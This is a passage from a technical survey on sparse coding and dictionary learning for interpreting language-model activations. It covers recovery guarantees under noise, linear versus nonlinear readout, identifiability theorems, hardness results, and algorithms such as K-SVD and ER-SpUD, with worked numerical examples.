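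FISTA, a faster version of ISTA, has the same solutions. It takes each step from a point slightly beyond the latest code, in the direction of the most recent change. After n steps, the guaranteed bound on the gap between the objective and its minimum shrinks like 1/n², compared with 1/n for ISTA. A related method, iterative hard thresholding, keeps the k largest entries after each step without shrinking them and sets the rest to zero.

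### What noise does to the guarantees

Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006), in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise*, note that finding sparse codes under noise is unstable in general, and establish that sufficiently sparse codes and a favorable dictionary can make it stable. The RIP gives a short version of the argument. Suppose two k-sparse codes each reproduce x to within an error η. Their activations are then at most 2η apart, so the codes themselves differ by at most

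2η/√(1 − δ₂ₖ)

With δ₂ₖ = 0.4, the limit is about 2.6η. For the earlier pair of atoms one degree apart, δ₂ is 0.99985 and the limit is about 162η.

That result applies to codes that fit, whichever method found them. Basis pursuit needs a slightly stronger condition. Emmanuel Candès proved in 2008 that if δ₂ₖ is below √2 − 1, about 0.41, a version of basis pursuit that tolerates errors up to η finds a code whose error is at most a constant times η (recounted in Vompa, 2026, *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*). Small coefficients may still disappear, because a feature whose strength is below the error is hard to distinguish from an absent one.

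For language models, the size of η is a serious problem. If a dictionary explains 65% of the variance, as for Claude 3 Sonnet, the remainder is about 0.59 times as long as a typical activation, measured from the mean. Even with δ₂ₖ = 0.4, two equally good codes could differ by about 1.5 times the activation's length, so the guarantee is not useful. The remainder is also unlikely to be random noise, since it may contain features that the dictionary lacks.

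### Linear representation and linear readout

Even when activations are linear in the features, a linear map may be unable to read the features back, as the three atoms show. A linear probe for the second feature would be a vector b with b · d₂ = 1 and b · d₁ = b · d₃ = 0. No such b exists, because the atoms sum to zero and so their dot products with b must also sum to zero. The non-negative sparse decoder still recovers all three features whenever at most two are active.

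Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, call these two properties linear representation and linear accessibility. Representation requires x = Dz. Accessibility requires each feature i to have a probe bᵢ such that bᵢ · x is within ε of zᵢ for every k-sparse code z with entries between −1 and 1. They ask how many dimensions each property needs.

With a nonlinear decoder such as basis pursuit, a suitably chosen D allows exact recovery with on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions. For linear readout, Garg and colleagues prove that on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough for a fixed ε, and that at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary. Both methods allow exponentially many features when k is small, but the number of dimensions needed grows much faster for linear readout as more features are active at once.

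The square comes from interference. Each active feature j adds zⱼ(bᵢ · dⱼ) to the reading for feature i. In the worst case all k contributions have the same sign, so each dot product must be below about ε/k. Random directions achieve this when d is of order (k/ε)² log m.

The lower bound must hold for every arrangement of probes and atoms. The matrix of dot products between probes and atoms has rank at most d, and a matrix with large diagonal and small off-diagonal entries must have a high rank. So if d is too small, every large group of features contains a pair that interferes. Turán's theorem from graph theory then implies that some probe picks up interference from at least 2k other features. At least k of these contributions have the same sign, and activating k such features together pushes the error past ε.

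A feature's probe need not point in the same direction as its atom. Garg and colleagues construct dictionaries whose atoms all point in nearly the same direction. The features remain linearly readable because each probe is almost perpendicular to the other features' atoms. The coherence of such a dictionary is close to 1, so the coherence bound would guarantee recovery only for k = 1. High coherence suggests that recovery may fail but does not prove that it will.

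Adding a bias and a rectifier (ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero) after the probe does not improve the scaling. Both preserve the order of the readings, so if they can separate inputs with a feature from inputs without it, a threshold on the linear reading can too. ISTA avoids this limit by repeatedly subtracting the contributions of the features it has already estimated.

### How many dimensions in practice

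*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a million features, of which 100 are active at once. By its estimates, nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear readout needs about 20,000. A typical hidden size of 4,096 lies between the two.

These figures are only orders of magnitude because they are computed from k log(m/k) and (k²/log k) log(m/k) with every constant set to one. The nonlinear figure also assumes suitably random feature directions, which training may not produce.

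The linear figure also relies on a lower bound that Garg and colleagues proved only for ε above √5 · k^1.5/√m, which is about 2.2 in this example. A probe that always returned zero would have a smaller error, since no coefficient is larger than 1. Their companion theorem for features that are either on or off would cover the example as stated, but its proof appears to need more than about 4k³ features, or four million here.

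Including the constants changes the numbers considerably. The construction that Garg and colleagues use for their upper bound would need about 2.6 million dimensions, which is more than the number of features. This assumes that ε is one half, which is enough to tell active features from inactive ones, and allows a 1% chance that the random directions don't work.

Many of those dimensions are needed only because readout must work for *every* combination of 100 features. Vompa instead fixes one combination and draws the directions at random. The contributions to the interference then have random signs and largely cancel, so their sum grows like √k instead of k. The number of dimensions needed falls to order k log m, which is linear in k, as it is for nonlinear recovery. With the tolerance and failure rate above and no noise, Vompa's formula gives about 15,300 dimensions. In simulations with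 up to 24 active features and 4,096 atoms, a Gaussian approximation to the same calculation predicted the failure rate closely when failures were rare.

The result assumes that the directions are independent of which features occur together, which may well be false in a trained network. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which can have similar directions because they often co-occur. Their interference helps a linear probe on ordinary text but can mislead it on a phrase such as "Christmas in July".

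## When the data determine the dictionary

Nobody knows a real network's dictionary in advance, so a researcher who has learned one from recorded activations needs to know whether a quite different dictionary would have explained them equally well. This is the question of dictionary identifiability. Several theorems resolve it when every activation is exactly a sum of at most k atoms, and some also allow a little noise.

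### Atoms as intersections

Activations whose support is {1, 2} are different mixtures of d₁ and d₂, so together they spread over the plane through the origin that contains both atoms. In general, activations that share a support of k linearly independent atoms fill a k-dimensional subspace. A few of them are enough to determine the subspace, but even all of them together don't show which vectors in it are the atoms, because any two non-parallel vectors in a plane can be combined to produce every other vector in that plane.

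A support that overlaps with {1, 2}, such as {2, 3}, supplies the missing information. Activations with support {2, 3} fill another plane that also contains d₂. If the two planes share only one line, that line determines d₂ up to length and sign. The uniqueness proofs first show that the data determine the subspaces, and then that the subspaces' intersections determine the atoms.

### Five atoms in four dimensions

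Suppose five atoms lie in a four-dimensional space and any four of them are linearly independent, as is almost certain for randomly drawn atoms. Each activation uses two atoms, and only five of the ten possible pairs ever occur: 12, 23, 34, 45 and 51. Pairs that share an atom, such as 12 and 23, span planes that meet in the line of that atom. Pairs that share no atom, such as 12 and 34, span planes that meet only at zero, because their four atoms are linearly independent.

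Suppose a rival dictionary, also with five atoms, gives every activation a code with at most two non-zero entries. Five atoms form only ten pairs, so if a plane contains eleven activations, no two of them parallel, at least two of the activations must use the same rival pair. Because those two activations are not parallel, they determine the plane, so both atoms of the pair lie in it.

Each of the five planes must therefore contain two rival atoms, which makes ten placements in total. No atom can lie in more than two planes, because among any three of the planes at least two meet only at zero. Five atoms can therefore account for ten placements only if each lies in two planes. The only lines that lie in two planes are those of the true atoms, so the rival dictionary is the original one, up to order, scale and sign. The 55 activations were enough to establish this.

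The argument relies on knowing that there are five atoms. A rival dictionary with six could replace d₁ with two arbitrary vectors, one in plane 12 and one in plane 51. The first spans plane 12 with d₂, and the second spans plane 51 with d₅, so every activation still has a two-atom code. The other four atoms remain, but the data do not determine which of the five is replaced. With ten atoms, a rival dictionary can use a separate pair for each plane and need not contain any of the true atoms.

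More varied supports protect against this. Suppose all ten pairs occur, again with enough activations in each plane. Each plane needs two atoms, so there are twenty places to fill. A true atom lies in four planes and any other vector lies in at most one. A six-atom rival must therefore contain all five true atoms, since with only four it could fill at most 4 × 4 + 2 = 18 places. Its sixth atom is spurious and might, for instance, point along a single recorded activation, which saves one non-zero entry. A dictionary that omits a true atom now needs at least eight atoms, because four separate vectors have to replace the missing one.

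Less variety has the opposite effect. If features 1 and 2 occur only together, the data show the plane they span but not the two atoms. With k = 3, the supports {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 4} give two three-dimensional subspaces that meet in this same plane, so additional features do not help. A one-sided dependence is enough to cause trouble. If feature 1 occurs only when feature 2 does, then for any number c

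z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ = z₁(d₁ + cd₂) + (z₂ − cz₁)d₂

and the atom d₁ + cd₂ can replace d₁ without making any code less sparse.

### The uniqueness theorems

Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*, proved the first general theorem on when the data determine the dictionary. As Bruckstein and colleagues summarise it, the theorem applies when each activation combines k atoms and k is less than half the spark of the true dictionary (the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of atoms). If the activations are also sufficiently diverse, any dictionary that represents them equally sparsely is the true one, up to reordering and rescaling. "Sufficiently diverse" means there are at least k + 1 activations for every possible set of k atoms, with no accidental linear dependence among them.

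The original theorem also required the rival dictionary, like the true one, to have a large spark, and its codes to be as diverse as the true codes. This is awkward in practice because a learning algorithm doesn't guarantee that its output meets these conditions. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) removed them, so the rival can be any dictionary with m atoms that gives every activation a k-sparse code.

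One of Hillar and Sommer's proofs is easy to follow in the five-atom example. They draw three random activations from each of the ten planes, thirty in all. With probability one, three of these activations are linearly dependent only if they come from the same plane. A plane spanned by a rival pair of atoms can therefore contain at most three of them. The ten rival planes must together contain all thirty activations, so each contains exactly three, all from one true plane. The rival planes are thus the true planes in some order. For larger k, they intersect subspaces whose supports differ in one atom to get subspaces of dimension k − 1, and repeat until only lines remain.

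Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) showed in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation of noisy signals* that the data can determine the dictionary even if most supports never occur. Their theorem requires a collection of supports in which each atom belongs to the same number r of supports, and the supports containing a given atom have no other atom in common. The five neighbouring pairs meet both conditions, with r = 2. So do the rows and columns of a square grid. If 25 atoms form a five-by-five grid and k = 5, the ten rows and columns are enough, out of 53,130 possible supports, because each atom is the only one shared by its row and its column.

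The number of activations still grows quickly. In the table below, C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k atoms from m.

| Theorem | Supports that must occur | Sufficient number of activations | m = 5, k = 2 | m = 512, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aharon and colleagues, with conditions on the rival | all | (k + 1) C(m, k) | 30 | 1.7 trillion |
| Hillar and Sommer, random codes | all | (k + 1) C(m, k) | 30 | 1.7 trillion |
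| Hillar and Sommer, one fixed set of codes that works for every suitable dictionary | all | k C(m, k)² | 200 | 4 × 10²³ |
| Garfinkle and Hillar, atoms in a circle | m runs of k neighbouring atoms | m(k − 1) C(m, k) + m | 55 | 590 trillion |

Garfinkle and Hillar need far fewer supports, but they still need enough activations to rule out every way a rival dictionary could distribute them among its own C(m, k) supports. No language model will supply that much data, because with 34 million atoms and 300 active at once, the number of possible supports has more than 1,600 digits.

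These numbers are sufficient, but nobody knows how far they exceed what is necessary. Garfinkle and Hillar report that in small simulations the probability of success approached one with a small fraction of the number they guarantee is enough. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (Cohen and Gillis, 2019) proves a much smaller bound, of order m³/(m − k)², for complete dictionaries, which have exactly as many atoms as dimensions. The bound holds if the activations are well spread among the subspaces spanned by m − 1 atoms. With 512 atoms and k = 5, it is about 520 times an unspecified constant. Cohen and Gillis also found that some earlier published results cannot be right when k = m − 1, which is far less sparse than the cases of interest here.

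A unique dictionary does not require unique codes. Garfinkle and Hillar give an example with six atoms in five dimensions. Five are the coordinate directions, and the sixth is d₆ = d₁ + d₃ + d₅. Only the neighbouring pairs 12, 23, 34, 45, 56 and 61 occur. Atoms 1, 3, 5 and 6 are linearly dependent, so the spark is 4 and the usual condition for k = 2 fails. But no two observed pairs together contain all four of these atoms, so the planes of any two pairs intersect only along a shared atom, or at the origin if they share none, and the data still determine the dictionary. Some activations remain ambiguous, such as d₆ − d₅, which equals d₁ + d₃, because both codes have two non-zero entries.

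The right dictionary also need not look meaningful. Hillar and Sommer describe an experiment in which a random matrix compressed 16 × 16 pixel patches of photographs to half as many numbers. The atoms learned from the compressed patches looked like noise, but correlating the codes with the original patches recovered the oriented edges that dictionary learning finds in uncompressed photographs. An atom's meaning may therefore be visible only in the inputs on which it is active.

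### Noise and an unknown number of atoms

With noise, recovery can only be approximate. If two dictionaries each reproduce every recorded activation to within η, their reconstructions differ by at most ε = 2η. Garfinkle and Hillar prove that if one of the dictionaries meets their conditions and ε is small enough, the two dictionaries' atoms agree to within C₁ε after reordering and rescaling. The constant C₁ depends on the angles between the subspaces and on how well the activations cover them. If two planes meet at a shallow angle, a small tilt of either one moves their intersection a long way, so C₁ is large.

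The simplest case, k = 1, shows why ε needs a limit. If two atoms of length one lie at an angle θ to each other and each occurs alone with strength one, the line halfway between them passes within sin(θ/2) of both. Once ε reaches that value, a single atom along that line can replace the pair. The theorem holds for every smaller ε. The limit is about 0.71 for perpendicular atoms but less than 0.009 for atoms one degree apart. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary leaves a remainder corresponding to an ε of about 1.2 in these units, which exceeds even the larger limit.

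The theorem also covers a rival with more than m atoms. If it has m′, at least

m − (r − 1)(m′ − m)

of the true atoms survive. For the five neighbouring pairs and six atoms, this gives four, as the direct count did. When all ten pairs occur, r is 4 and the formula guarantees only two, although in fact all five survive. The guarantee is therefore sometimes far too cautious. In the other direction, no dictionary with fewer than m atoms can fit the data at all if the theorem's conditions hold.

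Most practical methods limit the *average* number of active atoms rather than imposing the same k on every activation. Garfinkle and Hillar extend their result to the dictionary that minimises the total number of non-zero entries. This requires more data, because a rival dictionary can now use more atoms for some activations and fewer for others. In the five-pair example, the number of activations needed per plane rises from 11 to 61.

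A researcher can apply these theorems without knowing the true dictionary, by checking their conditions on the dictionary and codes she has learned. If the conditions hold, every other solution of the same size and sparsity must be close to hers, including the true one if the activations are k-sparse sums of that many atoms. However, Garfinkle and Hillar note that there is no known efficient way to do the full check.

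If two different dictionaries fit the same activations equally well and equally sparsely, at least one of the theorems' conditions must be false. The GPT-2 small dictionaries that Dhor and Chen trained, for example, differed considerably between random starts. The theorems do not identify which condition is false, and training may also have failed to find the best solution.

### Local results for the L1 objective

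Most algorithms minimise the L1 norm of the codes instead of the number of non-zero entries, and fix the length of each atom. A dictionary that is unique under the non-zero count is not necessarily optimal under the L1 norm. In *Dictionary Identification*, Gribonval and Schnass (2009) asked when the true dictionary and codes are a local minimum of the L1 objective, so that no small change to the atoms can lower it.

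For two atoms in a plane, one can derive the condition by hand. Tilt d₂ slightly toward d₁, replacing it with d₂ + td₁ for a small number t and rescaling to length one. To keep the fit exact, z₁ has to become z₁ − tz₂. Wherever feature 1 was absent, this creates a new non-zero entry and adds |tz₂| to the objective. Where feature 1 was present, the objective rises or falls depending on the signs of the two coefficients. Rescaling multiplies z₂ by about 1 + tc, where c is the cosine between the atoms. The tilt raises the objective in both directions if

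|c Σ|z₂| − Σ sign(z₁)z₂| < Σ′ |z₂|

where the sums on the left run over all activations, sign(0) counts as zero, and the sum on the right includes only those without feature 1. The same must hold with the two atoms exchanged.

If the signs are balanced, the second term on the left is close to zero. |c| must then be smaller than the share of feature 2's total strength that occurs without feature 1, so features with similar directions must often occur apart. With c = 0.5, two features that each occur independently on 10% of inputs easily meet this condition, since the share is about 90%. If 60% of feature 2's strength comes when feature 1 is also present, the share is 40% and the true dictionary is not even a local minimum, so an algorithm that started there would move away from it.

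Gribonval and Schnass found that when the m atoms form a sufficiently incoherent basis and the codes are random and sparse, the true dictionary is a local minimum with high probability once there are at least about Cm log m activations, for some constant C. For 512 atoms, this is roughly 3,200 times C. This number is small, but the conclusion is weaker because there may be other local minima, including lower ones, so an algorithm benefits only if it starts close enough to the true dictionary.

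A basis is also not overcomplete. Geng and Wright (2014) proved a local result for overcomplete dictionaries, and Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach (2015) proved one for a penalised objective that allows noise and outliers. Schnass's *On the Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionaries via the Minimisation Principle Underlying K-SVD* studies a criterion that minimises reconstruction error and limits the number of active atoms. Its results cover overcomplete dictionaries that form a tight frame, meaning that the atoms cover all directions evenly, with codes drawn from a symmetric distribution.

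All these results rest on assumptions about how the data arose that are hard to justify for a language model. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) instead derives conditions that any local optimum must satisfy, whatever the data. Its objective is closer to that of sparse autoencoders, with an L1 penalty, non-negative codes and inexact reconstruction. For each atom, the paper takes the codes of all activations on which the atom is off, centres them and rescales each entry. The vector of the atom's negated cosines with the other atoms must then lie within the region these codes enclose. As a result, no atom in an optimal dictionary is active only when another particular atom is.

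Researchers can measure this condition on trained autoencoders. Dorrell found that they satisfy it on their training data, but increasingly fail it on data sets that differ more from that data. Satisfying the condition shows that an autoencoder is close to an optimum of its training objective. It doesn't show that the atoms are the network's own features, because the optimum has to satisfy the condition even when those features do not. For example, if the network has a feature that occurs only together with another, the dictionary that optimizes the objective will represent the two in some other way.

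### Penalising volume

A different objective might have the true dictionary as its only global minimum. Hu and Huang achieved this for complete dictionaries in 2023, according to *Global Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionary Learning via L1 and Volume Minimization* (Sun and Huang, 2025). Their method minimises |det D|, the volume of the box whose edges are the atoms, while limiting the total absolute strength of each atom across the data set. This global result requires on the order of m log m activations, the same order as the local results.

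An overcomplete D is not square and has no determinant. Sun and Huang therefore use det(DDᵀ), which equals the sum of the squared volumes of the boxes formed by every choice of d atoms. Their criterion is equivalent to

minimise ½ log det(DDᵀ) + √d · (s₁² + … + sₘ²)^(1/2) subject to X = DZ

where sᵢ is the sum of the absolute values of atom i's coefficients over all activations. Longer atoms reduce the second term but increase the first, so there is no need to fix their lengths. Sun and Huang prove that under certain conditions every solution contains the true dictionary. The codes are then unique as well, if basis pursuit would recover them from that dictionary.

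Their main condition is on the codes, with each atom's coefficients scaled so that their absolute values sum to one. If each activation's code is multiplied by a weight between −1 and 1 and the results are added, the possible sums fill a region inside a cube with one axis per atom. This region must contain the ball of radius one if the dictionary is complete, and a larger set if it is overcomplete.

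With this larger set, the condition fails if any two atoms occur together in even one activation, which makes it much more restrictive than Sun and Huang suggest. For any two atoms, the set includes a point where both of their coordinates are 1 and another where they are 1 and −1. An atom's coordinate can reach 1 only if the weight of every activation containing that atom has the same sign as the atom's coefficient there, and it can reach −1 only if every such weight has the opposite sign to the coefficient. If an activation contains both atoms, reaching the first point requires their coefficients to have the same sign and reaching the second requires them to have opposite signs, so the two points cannot both be reached.

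As stated, the theorem therefore covers overcomplete dictionaries only when one atom is active at a time. This conflicts with Sun and Huang's claim that random codes with several active atoms meet the condition with high probability once the number of activations is of order (m²/d) log(m²/d). The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so their criterion may still recover dictionaries from data with several active atoms, and they support it with experiments on synthetic data. But a general global guarantee for overcomplete dictionaries would need a different condition.

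### Independence and paired observations

Properties other than sparsity can also distinguish a dictionary from the alternatives. Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the strengths of different features are statistically independent and that their distributions are not Gaussian. Overcomplete versions of ICA typically rely on this independence instead of sparsity, as Barin-Pacela and colleagues note.

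If two features are always present, the subspace argument can recover only the plane spanned by their two atoms. But if their strengths are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the activations fill a parallelogram whose sides give the directions of both atoms. If the strengths are Gaussian instead, the activations form an elliptical cloud that many different pairs of atoms could have produced.

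The same idea works with more atoms than dimensions. Along any direction u, the variance of the activations is Σ σᵢ²(u · dᵢ)², where σᵢ² is the variance of feature i. This sum can be decomposed into squares in many ways, so variances and covariances do not determine the atoms. The fourth cumulant along u, a statistic that is zero for a Gaussian distribution, is Σ κᵢ(u · dᵢ)⁴, where κᵢ is the fourth cumulant of feature i. A sum of fourth powers usually has only one decomposition if there are not too many atoms.

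ICA's independence assumption is strong for text, where related features tend to appear together. Sparse uniqueness theorems allow such correlations, provided each feature in a correlated pair sometimes occurs without the other. ICA, however, does not require features to be absent from most inputs.

Another source of information is a pair of inputs that differ in only a few features. Subtracting one activation from the other gives

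x′ − x = D(z′ − z)

and the difference z′ − z can be sparse even when neither code is. Shruti Joshi and colleagues used paired observations in this way in 2025. Their condition for identifying the dictionary requires variety in which features change, much as the earlier theorems require variety in which features are present.

Paired data can separate two features that are always present if one sometimes changes while the other stays the same. The difference between the paired activations then lies along a single atom. For example, a researcher could compare a sentence with its translation and with a version in another tense. The researcher has to find or construct such pairs, however, and features that always change together remain mixed.

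### The assumptions side by side

For a real model, researchers can test most of the assumptions behind the sparse uniqueness theorems only on the learned dictionary and codes.

| Assumption | What it does | Can it be checked on a real model? |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity: each activation uses at most k atoms | Confines activations to a limited number of small subspaces | Partly. The learned codes have a measurable k, but the method or its settings largely determine it. |
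| Distinct atoms: the spark exceeds 2k, or the atoms in any two observed supports are independent | Prevents subspaces from meeting outside the atoms they share | Partly. The full spark is too expensive to compute, and coherence gives only a cautious bound. Testing the observed supports of a learned dictionary is easier. |
| Varied supports: the supports containing an atom have no other atom in common | Reduces intersections of subspaces to single lines | Yes for learned codes, by looking for atoms that never occur without another. Features that the dictionary has merged will escape this test. |
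| Varied strengths: enough activations on each support, with no accidental dependence | Determines each subspace | Yes for learned codes, but with hundreds of active atoms few supports will occur often enough. |
| Small noise | Keeps the recovered atoms close to the true ones | The length of the remainder is easy to measure. The amount the theorem tolerates is generally too expensive to compute. |
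| Known size: the dictionary has m atoms, or only slightly more | Prevents a rival from replacing one atom with several | No. Researchers can compare dictionaries of different sizes, but the true number of features is unknown. |

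## Algorithms that search for the dictionary

Even when the activations determine a single dictionary, someone still has to find it. With an L1 penalty, the usual objective is

minimise ½‖X − DZ‖² + λ‖Z‖₁, with every atom of length at most one

where Z holds the codes of all N activations as its columns. With D fixed, the problem is convex and splits into a separate sparse coding problem for each activation. With Z fixed, it is a least-squares problem in D with a limit on lengths, which is also convex. The joint problem is not convex, because D and Z multiply each other.

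The objective is not jointly convex in the dictionary and the coefficients, even for a single activation with one coordinate. Let x = 1 and λ = 0.1, so the objective is ½(1 − dz)² + 0.1|z|. It equals 0.1 at d = z = 1 and at d = z = −1, but 0.5 at their midpoint, d = z = 0. A convex function is never higher at a midpoint than at both ends. The same thing happens with larger dictionaries, since flipping the signs of the m atoms or reordering them, with matching changes to the coefficients, gives up to 2ᵐ · m! equally good copies of any solution. Any of these copies would do, but an algorithm may stop at a worse solution that no small change improves.

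### Hardness

*On the Computational Intractability of Exact and Approximate Dictionary Learning* (Tillmann, 2014) proves that it is NP-hard to find a dictionary that reproduces X exactly with as few non-zero coefficients as possible. This holds even for square dictionaries, where m = d. If D is invertible, then Z = D⁻¹X, so the task is to find an invertible matrix whose product with X is as sparse as possible, which was already known to be NP-hard. Tillmann also showed that, under a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm is guaranteed to come within a factor of 2^((log d)^(1−ε)) of the minimum number of non-zero coefficients, for any ε > 0. This factor grows faster than any power of log d.

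Learning a dictionary can be hard even when sparse coding, which is NP-hard in general, is easy. In *Computational Intractability of Dictionary Learning for Sparse Representation*, Razaviyayn, Tseng and Luo (2015) proved that minimising the squared error is NP-hard even with two atoms and one active atom per activation. Coding then only requires comparing each activation with two atoms, but deciding which activations should share an atom is still hard. Their proof turns this decision into the problem of dividing a graph's nodes into two groups with as many links as possible between them, relative to the product of the groups' sizes.

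Both results concern the worst case, and an X that really came from a sparse, well-spread dictionary may be much easier.

### Alternating minimisation

Most practical methods start with a guess for the dictionary D, often random, then alternate between two steps, each easier than finding D and the sparse codes together. They find sparse codes for the activations with D held fixed, then improve D with those codes held fixed.

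Olshausen and Field improved the dictionary by gradient descent. After coding an activation, they computed the residual r = x − Dz and made the update

D ← D + η r zᵀ

averaged over a batch, where η is a small step size. Atom i therefore moves by ηzᵢr, toward whatever the current code failed to explain, in proportion to its own coefficient. If the atom (1, 0) has coefficient 2, the residual is (0, 0.5) and η = 0.1, the atom moves to (1, 0.1). The algorithm must also keep the atoms' lengths under control.

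The method of optimal directions (1999) instead solves the least-squares problem for D exactly in each round, giving D = XZᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹. This takes fewer rounds, but uses all the data at once and requires inverting an m × m matrix.

Online dictionary learning, which Julien Mairal and colleagues described in 2010, handles data that arrive in a stream. For each new activation, it computes the code z with an L1 penalty and adds to two running totals:

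A ← A + zzᵀ and B ← B + xzᵀ

It then goes through the atoms, replacing each dⱼ by

dⱼ + (bⱼ − Daⱼ)/Aⱼⱼ

where aⱼ and bⱼ are the j-th columns of A and B, and shortens the result to length one if it is longer. This is the best choice of dⱼ for all the activations so far, given their recorded codes and the other atoms. The activations themselves can be thrown away. The recorded codes came from earlier versions of the dictionary, so the method minimises a stand-in for the true objective, which becomes more accurate as D settles down. Memory no longer depends on N, but A has m² entries. That is about 270 million for 16,384 atoms and over 10¹⁵ for the 34 million atoms of the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary.

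An algorithm can update the dictionary before the coding step is finished. Razaviyayn and colleagues alternate one ISTA step on all the codes with one simple step on the dictionary, and prove that this converges to the set of stationary points, where no small change improves the objective to first order. A stationary point may still be far from the best solution.

### One K-SVD update

K-SVD, which Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein also published in 2006, changes an atom and its coefficients together. The coding step gives each activation at most k atoms, usually by orthogonal matching pursuit. Then, for each atom j in turn, the algorithm:

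1. selects the activations that use atom j;
2. subtracts the contributions of all their other atoms, leaving a matrix Eⱼ;
3. finds the closest rank-one matrix to Eⱼ, σuvᵀ, by singular value decomposition;
4. replaces the atom with u and its non-zero coefficients with the entries of σvᵀ.

One atom can contribute only a rank-one matrix, meaning a matrix whose columns are all multiples of a single vector. The update leaves out the activations that do not use the atom, so their coefficients stay at zero and the update cannot make any code less sparse.

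A small example has two atoms, d₁ = (1, 0, 0) and d₂ = (0, 0, 1), and three activations, x₁ = (2, 1, 0), x₂ = (1, 2, 3) and x₃ = (0, 0, 2). The dictionary is too small to be overcomplete, but its size makes the arithmetic easy. The codes are (2, 0), (1, 3) and (0, 2), and the total squared error is 1 + 4 + 0 = 5.

To update d₁, we keep x₁ and x₂ and subtract 3d₂ from x₂:

```
       2  1                        1.5  1.5
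E₁ =   1  2      closest rank-one  1.5  1.5
       0  0      matrix:           0    0
```

The singular value is 3, and the new atom d₁ is (1, 1, 0)/√2, with a coefficient of 3/√2, or about 2.12, in both activations. The total squared error falls from 5 to 1. The update of d₂ then uses the new d₁ and tilts d₂ to about (−0.12, 0.12, 0.99), so that d₂ accounts for some of the residual that d₁ leaves in x₂. The error falls to 0.65.

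An atom update can never increase the squared error, because the old atom and its coefficients are among the rank-one matrices it chooses from, but the algorithm can still get stuck. Suppose four features occur equally often, one at a time and with strength one. Features 1 and 2 are 60 degrees apart, and all other pairs are perpendicular. The dictionary's first atom lies halfway between features 1 and 2, its second and third match features 3 and 4, and its fourth lies halfway between features 3 and 4. With k = 1, the coding step never chooses the fourth atom, so the algorithm never updates it. The first atom is already the best single direction for features 1 and 2, so the dictionary stays the same, even though the true dictionary would have zero error. Implementations often replace an unused atom with a badly reconstructed activation, which would solve this case, but K-SVD is not guaranteed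 to find the best dictionary in general.

### Recovery in polynomial time

Guarantees of that kind require assumptions about how the activations were generated. Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, gave the first such guarantee for a fast algorithm, which applies to square dictionaries. The algorithm looks for the rows of Z, each of which lists one feature's strengths across the data set. If D is invertible, every row of Z is a weighted sum wᵀX of the rows of X, and if the codes are random and sparse, the rows of Z are the sparsest such sums. The algorithm therefore minimises ‖wᵀX‖₁ subject to w · r = 1, where r is the sum of two activation vectors. This constraint rules out w = 0. The algorithm solves this linear programme for many pairs of activation vectors, then keeps the sparsest linearly independent results.

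ER-SpUD succeeds with high probability when codes have at most about √d non-zero entries on average and there are at least about d² log² d activations. *An improved analysis of the ER-SpUD dictionary learning algorithm* (2016) and *A note on the sample complexity of the Er-SpUD algorithm* (2016) show that about d log d activations are enough for slightly modified versions. The method does not extend to overcomplete dictionaries, because it needs an exact linear probe for a feature to obtain that feature's row, and when there are more atoms than dimensions, not every feature generally has one.

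In 2013, Sanjeev Arora, Rong Ge and Ankur Moitra (*New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries*) and a second group, Alekh Agarwal and colleagues, found similar methods for overcomplete dictionaries that are incoherent, meaning that no cosine between atoms is much larger than 1/√d. Both methods compare pairs of activations. If all coefficients are 1 or −1 with random signs, the dot product of two activations with no atom in common is a sum of k² small terms that mostly cancel, and its typical size is k/√d. A shared atom adds 1 or −1 to this sum. When k is well below √d, a large dot product is therefore a sign of a shared atom, and clusters of similar activations reveal the atoms. For d = 2,304, the typical dot product without a shared atom is about 0.4 at k = 20 but 1.7 at k = 80, which is large enough to hide the contribution of a shared atom.

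Alternating minimisation also has guarantees if it starts close enough to the true dictionary. In *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2015) analysed updates much like those of Olshausen and Field, with codes that a simple neural circuit could compute. To find a starting point, they chose two activations, u and v, and weighted every activation x by (x · u)(x · v). If u and v share exactly one atom, the weighted data vary most along that atom.

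Recovering dictionaries with well over √d active atoms required more complex methods. Boaz Barak, Jonathan Kelner and David Steurer (2015) took the activations' components along a direction, raised them to a high power, and averaged them. This average is largest when the direction is near an atom. They searched for such directions with the sum-of-squares method, a sequence of increasingly large convex problems. *More algorithms for provable dictionary learning* (Arora, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2014) allows the number of active atoms, k, to be nearly linear in d (d divided by a power of log d), but the running time grows slightly faster than any polynomial.

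*Dictionary Learning for the Almost-Linear Sparsity Regime* (Novikov and White, 2022) turns the intersection argument from the uniqueness proofs into a polynomial-time algorithm that works at nearly linear sparsity. For each activation xⱼ, the algorithm weights all the others by their dot products with xⱼ and computes their covariance. The k leading directions of this covariance span approximately the same subspace as the atoms in xⱼ, and intersecting the subspaces from different activations gives the individual atoms. Further steps recover every support and sign exactly with high probability.

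| Work | Dictionary | Active atoms allowed | Activations needed | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spielman and colleagues | Square, invertible | About √d | About d² log² d; later d log d | Linear programmes |
| Arora, Ge and Moitra; Agarwal and colleagues | Incoherent, overcomplete | Nearly √d | Polynomial | Clustering similar activations |
| Arora and colleagues, 2015 | Incoherent, overcomplete | Nearly √d | Polynomial, fewer than earlier methods | Alternating updates |
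| Barak, Kelner and Steurer | Overcomplete | d^(1−γ) for any fixed γ > 0 | Polynomial, for a fixed accuracy | Sum of squares |
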